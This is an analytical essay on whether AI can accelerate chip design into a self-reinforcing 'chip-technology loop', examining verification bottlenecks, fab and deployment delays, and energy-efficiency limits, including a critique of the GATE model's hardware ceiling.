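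Verification is the clearest limit on the savings. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) describes how engineers can spend years checking a design's behaviour and correcting it over thousands of rounds. An agent can write tests and interpret failures, but it still has to wait for the simulations. According to Burt's *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (2026), Nvidia has given agents direct access to its simulation software and runs verification programs on its new Vera processor, where they are 1.5 times as fast as on a competing AMD system. If simulation accounts for half of verification time, that speedup shortens verification by a sixth. Vera is also helping Nvidia design its successor, Rosa, due in 2028. This is the weak feedback that Yudkowsky described, which comes from engineers using better computers.

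Downing (2026) observes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents also depend on the older programs to check their work. OpenAI and Synopsys want to make that combination more effective by training a model, GPT-Synopsys, to operate the design software itself. It would, for example, read a report of a timing failure and propose the next version of the circuit. Its usefulness would depend heavily on the quality of its proposals, since testing each poor one uses up expensive simulation time.

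Tests run by anyone other than the seller are less encouraging, but they go out of date quickly. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney et al., Nvidia, 2025) is a benchmark of 783 problems in hardware design and verification. The best language model of the time solved about a third of the code-writing problems on its first attempt, and models had particular trouble with verification. Those models are now several generations old, so the score is little evidence of what current models can do. The weakness in verification matters more, because engineers spend so much of their time on it.

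In OpenAI's more recent tests, from November, its models redesigned two small open-source processors over 9,881 scored runs, either by improving the existing code or by starting from a written specification. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score on both. Models generally did better from a specification, which suggests that they can plan a whole small processor as well as improve parts of one. But the task was easier than commercial design, because a model could leave out some of the original processor's functions and use up to 16 times its area, and the scoring did not check timing after layout.

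Goldie and Mirhoseini, who created AlphaChip, aim to have AI take over much more of the design process. They founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to bring about the chip-technology loop, and in January 2026 investors put $300 million into the company at a $4 billion valuation. Ricursive wants to shorten the whole path from architecture to finished layout. Eventually it wants to let companies order custom chips without employing chip designers, though they would still need a foundry to make the chips.

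## How long better designs take to become compute, and how far chips can improve

A new chip design adds nothing to AI research until enough chips made from it are running in data centres. This takes months if existing fabs can make the chip and years if they can't. The delay limits how often the chip-technology loop can repeat. Physics also limits the total improvement the loop can produce.

### From tape-out to data centre

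After tape-out, the foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils that carry the chip's pattern. Forethought estimates that a fab can begin printing a new design within weeks. Finished wafers come out much later because each goes through thousands of steps of printing, etching, coating and cleaning. A Samsung engineer who builds AI systems for one of the company's American fabs writes in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that a single run can take months.

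Engineers then test the first chips and usually find something to correct. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, an industry survey, found that only 5% of respondents in its main category of chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical figure at about 30%. The survey covers many kinds of chips, so the rate for AI chips may differ. Some of the corrections are presumably small, but even a small one requires new masks and more time in the fab.

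Working processors still need packaging, in which a factory connects each one to stacks of fast memory mounted beside it. Other companies make the memory, and a better processor design doesn't increase their output. A memory shortage would limit how many AI chips the industry can finish.

Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Building a new data centre typically takes one to two years, but a company can avoid most of that delay by putting new chips in one it already has.

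Producing new chips in volume also takes time. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so Forethought estimates that making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. An AI developer could benefit sooner by reserving the first deliveries for its largest training run.

### New designs, new nodes and new machines

The delay depends mostly on how much of the factory has to change.

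| Improvement | What has to happen after the research | Rough delay before volume production |
|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing process node | Masks, a wafer run, tests and usually a correction | several months to a year |
| New process node | The fab also has to raise the share of chips that work | 1 to 2 years |
| New node that needs many more machines | ASML delivers the machines, and the fab installs and tunes them | about 2 years |
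| New kind of lithography machine | ASML builds the machine, and the fab develops a process around it | about 1.5 to 3 years |

The range for a new design is an estimate from the steps above. The Samsung engineer gives one to two years for a new leading-edge process. Much of that time is spent raising yield, the share of chips that work, because a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. The two-year figure for new equipment comes from Epoch AI, which puts ASML's delivery time at 12 to 18 months. The last row is the sum of the time for yield work and the engineer's seven to nine months for assembling and installing a lithography machine. The first machine of a new type would probably take longer.

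None of these improvements necessarily requires a new fab, but when one does, the delay is longer. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or almost 1.9 years, from the start of construction to production. Regional averages ranged from 1.6 years in Japan to just over 2.1 years in Southeast Asia. These figures exclude time spent on permits and other preparation.

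More recent estimates don't suggest that construction has become faster. The engineering company Exyte estimates that the total time to build a fab is about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Epoch AI estimates about three years for TSMC's construction in Arizona, and four to five years for a new leading-edge fab when planning and permits are included. This delay slows the chip-technology loop only when an improvement requires a new fab.

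### Why hardware gains spread slowly

A better chip design improves only the chips that fabs make after adopting it, whereas better software can improve every chip already installed. Suppose the world's chips supply 100 units of compute, their number doubles every year and nobody retires any. The fabs then switch to a design that is twice as good, but make as many chips as they otherwise would have.

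| | Old design | Design twice as good | Software twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the switch | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After one year | 200 | 100 + 200 = 300 | 400 |
| After two years | 400 | 100 + 600 = 700 | 800 |

After one year, the new design provides 1.5 times the compute that would otherwise be available, and after two years it provides 1.75 times. The software doubles effective compute from the start.

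Retirements speed up the change. In *GATE*, about 30% of compute is retired each year, a rate Epoch AI took from GPU failures in the Titan supercomputer. At that rate, the design's advantage would be about 1.65 times after one year and 1.88 after two. Slower growth delays the change. If the number of chips doubled only every two years, with no retirements, the advantage after one year would be 1.3 times. The chip-technology loop therefore benefits from today's rapid growth in chip purchases and would weaken if spending levelled off.

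Manufacturing time also limits the gain from faster design. If a chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 months to reach useful volume, faster design can shorten only the first 24 of those 36 months.

| Design time | Whole cycle | Speed-up of the cycle | Share of the cycle after tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 36 months | – | 33% |
| 9 months, as OpenAI reported for Jalapeño | 21 months | 1.7 times | 57% |
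| 1 month | 13 months | 2.8 times | 92% |
| No time at all | 12 months | 3 times | 100% |

Cutting chip design time from 24 months to nine shortens the cycle by 15 months, and designing chips even faster can shorten it by at most nine more.

The delay limits the number of cycles, but progress could still accelerate if each cycle brought a larger improvement. For example, a larger AI workforce could put two generations' worth of ideas into one chip. Overlapping projects can also deliver improvements sooner, but they don't speed up the feedback, because the AI designing the next chip would still be running on older hardware.

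### How the models treat delay

Forethought says that in the chip-technology loop, bringing new technology into fabs takes months and printing the chips takes "many months." It factors these delays into its judgment of how suddenly an intelligence explosion could happen, but not into its 65% estimate that the loop would accelerate.

Davidson's 2023 model includes a one-year delay between a chip's design and its commercial release. That is an average over improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't, with a range from zero to two and a half years. After release, new chips still take months or years to make up a significant part of the world's compute.

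In *GATE*, the obstacle is cost. The faster the world adds compute, the more each addition costs, because suppliers of machines and materials can't keep up. With the default settings, the price of new compute is multiplied by

((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) / 8x

where x is the compute added in a year, as a fraction of the compute that already exists. Adding 10% costs about 1.3 times the normal price per unit, adding 50% costs 3.75 times and adding 100% costs ten times.

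This makes sense for building fabs, but it fits the chip-technology loop badly because x measures compute, not chips. Suppose the world is adding 50% a year when a design twice as good arrives. The same fabs could print the same number of chips and supply twice as much new compute. Under GATE's formula, the same spending would buy only 36% more new compute, as if the better chips had put extra strain on the supply chain. GATE therefore probably understates the benefit of a new design on an existing node. It may also overstate how quickly money can overcome delays, since Epoch AI acknowledges that the model doesn't explicitly represent sequential steps.

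### Which delays AI could shorten

Forethought answers that AI would also shorten the delays. It expects early progress in the quickest parts of the loop to speed up the rest. In its fastest scenario, a software explosion produces AI capable enough to cut hardware delays before the chip-technology loop starts.

Some delays come more from organisation than from physics. Exyte attributes slower American construction to permits and to builders not working around the clock. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Better planning, by people or AI, could probably shorten many other projects.

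AI could also save time by finding more faults before tape-out, which would let many chips skip a second trip through the fab. But first-silicon success fell between 2024 and 2026, while AI design tools were spreading, so AI has not yet removed this delay for most of the industry. The decline doesn't show that the tools failed, because chips also became more complex, and Siemens EDA warns against reading its results as simple cause and effect.

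Wafer runs will be harder to shorten. A wafer spends part of its time waiting for machines, so a fab can rush a few test wafers by moving them to the front of the queue, but it can't do that for every wafer. The Samsung engineer expects AI to speed up the diagnosis of defects enormously, but thinks fabs will still have to run real wafers, because nobody can fully simulate how thousands of steps interact.

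How much AI can shorten the development of a new chipmaking process depends more on how much it learns from each experiment than on how quickly it analyzes the results. Suppose a process needs six rounds of experiments, one after another, and each takes three months in the fab. Even with instant analysis, the total would be 18 months. If the AI ran better experiments and learned twice as much from each round, it would need only three rounds, which would take nine months.

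The Samsung engineer also estimates that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, growth in leading-edge capacity would rise from 14% a year to only about 17% or 18% over the next two to three years. The engineer describes this as a guess. The estimate also concerns the number of chips, so it does little to show how quickly existing fabs could switch to better ones.

For the longer run, Forethought points to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in about a day, as proof that nature can copy computing hardware very quickly. But Forethought concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and the example doesn't show how to make chips that fast. For the loop's early rounds, it seems much safer to assume that making chips will take months.

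### How much energy a computation needs

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. When a circuit erases one bit of information, it must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 uses about 240 million times as much for one 16-bit operation, although each operation involves many bits.

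Ordinary chips can't get close to Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present technology, called CMOS, could go. They added up two costs:

- **Switching transistors.** A transistor needs perhaps ten to a few hundred times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, because random heat would otherwise flip it. One 4-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 switches.
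- **Charging wires.** This cost depends on the wires' number, length and electrical capacitance, and on the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts it by three quarters.

At the middle of the ranges Ho and colleagues considered, the two energy uses are about equal. They drew thousands of combinations from these ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. A 16-bit number is four times as long, and the energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the length, so they divided the limit by 16 to compare it with the H100. The result was about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times.

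A 207-fold gain is between seven and eight doublings. GPUs have recently taken about 2.7 years to double their energy efficiency, so at that pace they would take about 21 years from the H100 to achieve the full gain. If AI cut the doubling time to one year, they would take less than eight. Chips newer than the H100 have already achieved some of the gain.

Without a new manufacturing process, better design can achieve only part of this improvement. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would need. Some of the extra transistors do essential work, such as control, so design alone would probably reduce the number by less than a factor of ten. Most of the remaining gains require lower voltages, shorter wires or transistors that switch with less energy, and therefore new nodes, which take longer to reach data centres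 than design changes do.

### Two orders of magnitude, or five?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology can improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six in total if it approaches Landauer's limit. Forethought counts a thousandfold increase in effective compute as one jump in capability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the current paradigm would provide about two thirds of a jump and all six orders of magnitude would provide two. Forethought expects software to provide about 12 orders of magnitude.

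Reversible computing might improve energy efficiency further. Landauer's limit applies only when a circuit erases information, and a reversible circuit would keep enough information to run each step backwards and recover most of the energy. Ho and colleagues left this out because it would require very different chips. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that the benefits would be far weaker on Earth than in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove.

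*GATE* allows an improvement of five orders of magnitude even without leaving CMOS, from 10¹⁸ to a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar. Part of the difference from Forethought's two orders of magnitude is legitimate, because *GATE* measures computation per dollar instead of per joule. Epoch AI assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which adds one order of magnitude. The ceiling also counts only the cost of electricity and treats the chips as free, although today the chip costs far more. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000.

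The rest of the difference appears to be a mistake. GATE's starting point is the H100's speed at 16-bit precision, but its ceiling uses the CMOS limit for 4-bit operations. GATE's appendix gives the 16-bit limit, about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, but GATE doesn't use it. With that figure the ceiling falls to about 10²², which leaves four orders of magnitude. A move to 4-bit arithmetic in AI could justify the original ceiling only if a 4-bit operation were as useful as a 16-bit one. Otherwise the extra operations would exaggerate the gain.

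### How the ceiling affects acceleration

In GATE, the ceiling slows progress long before chips reach it. The model multiplies the growth rate from the research equation by

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_start)

where H is hardware efficiency. This factor starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Halfway there, counting in orders of magnitude, it is one half. With GATE's default ceiling, growth falls to half its unconstrained rate after a 316-fold improvement. With the corrected ceiling, this happens after a 100-fold improvement.

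The slowdown works against the feedback from AI researchers. In a fully automated loop, that feedback multiplies growth by H^(λ − φ), where λ and φ are the exponents from the research equation. Combining this with the ceiling factor shows that progress accelerates only while

H_max / H > e^(1/(λ − φ))

With GATE's default values of 0.14 and 0.0769, the loop would slow down from the beginning, even though its return on research is 1.8. To prevent this, the ceiling would have to be more than seven million times current efficiency, but at the start it is only 100,000 times current efficiency.

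If λ is 0.4, as in the Stockfish estimate, the loop accelerates until efficiency is within a factor of 22 of the ceiling. The size of the headroom then matters a great deal:

| Room for improvement at the start | Improvement before the loop begins to slow |
|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude (Forethought, current paradigm) | 4.5 times |
| 4 orders of magnitude (GATE, corrected) | about 450 times |
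| 5 orders of magnitude (GATE, default) | about 4,500 times |

These results depend on the shape of GATE's ceiling factor, which Epoch AI chose for simplicity rather than from evidence about how technologies approach their limits. If chips could improve at full speed until they were very close to the limit, the loop would accelerate for longer.
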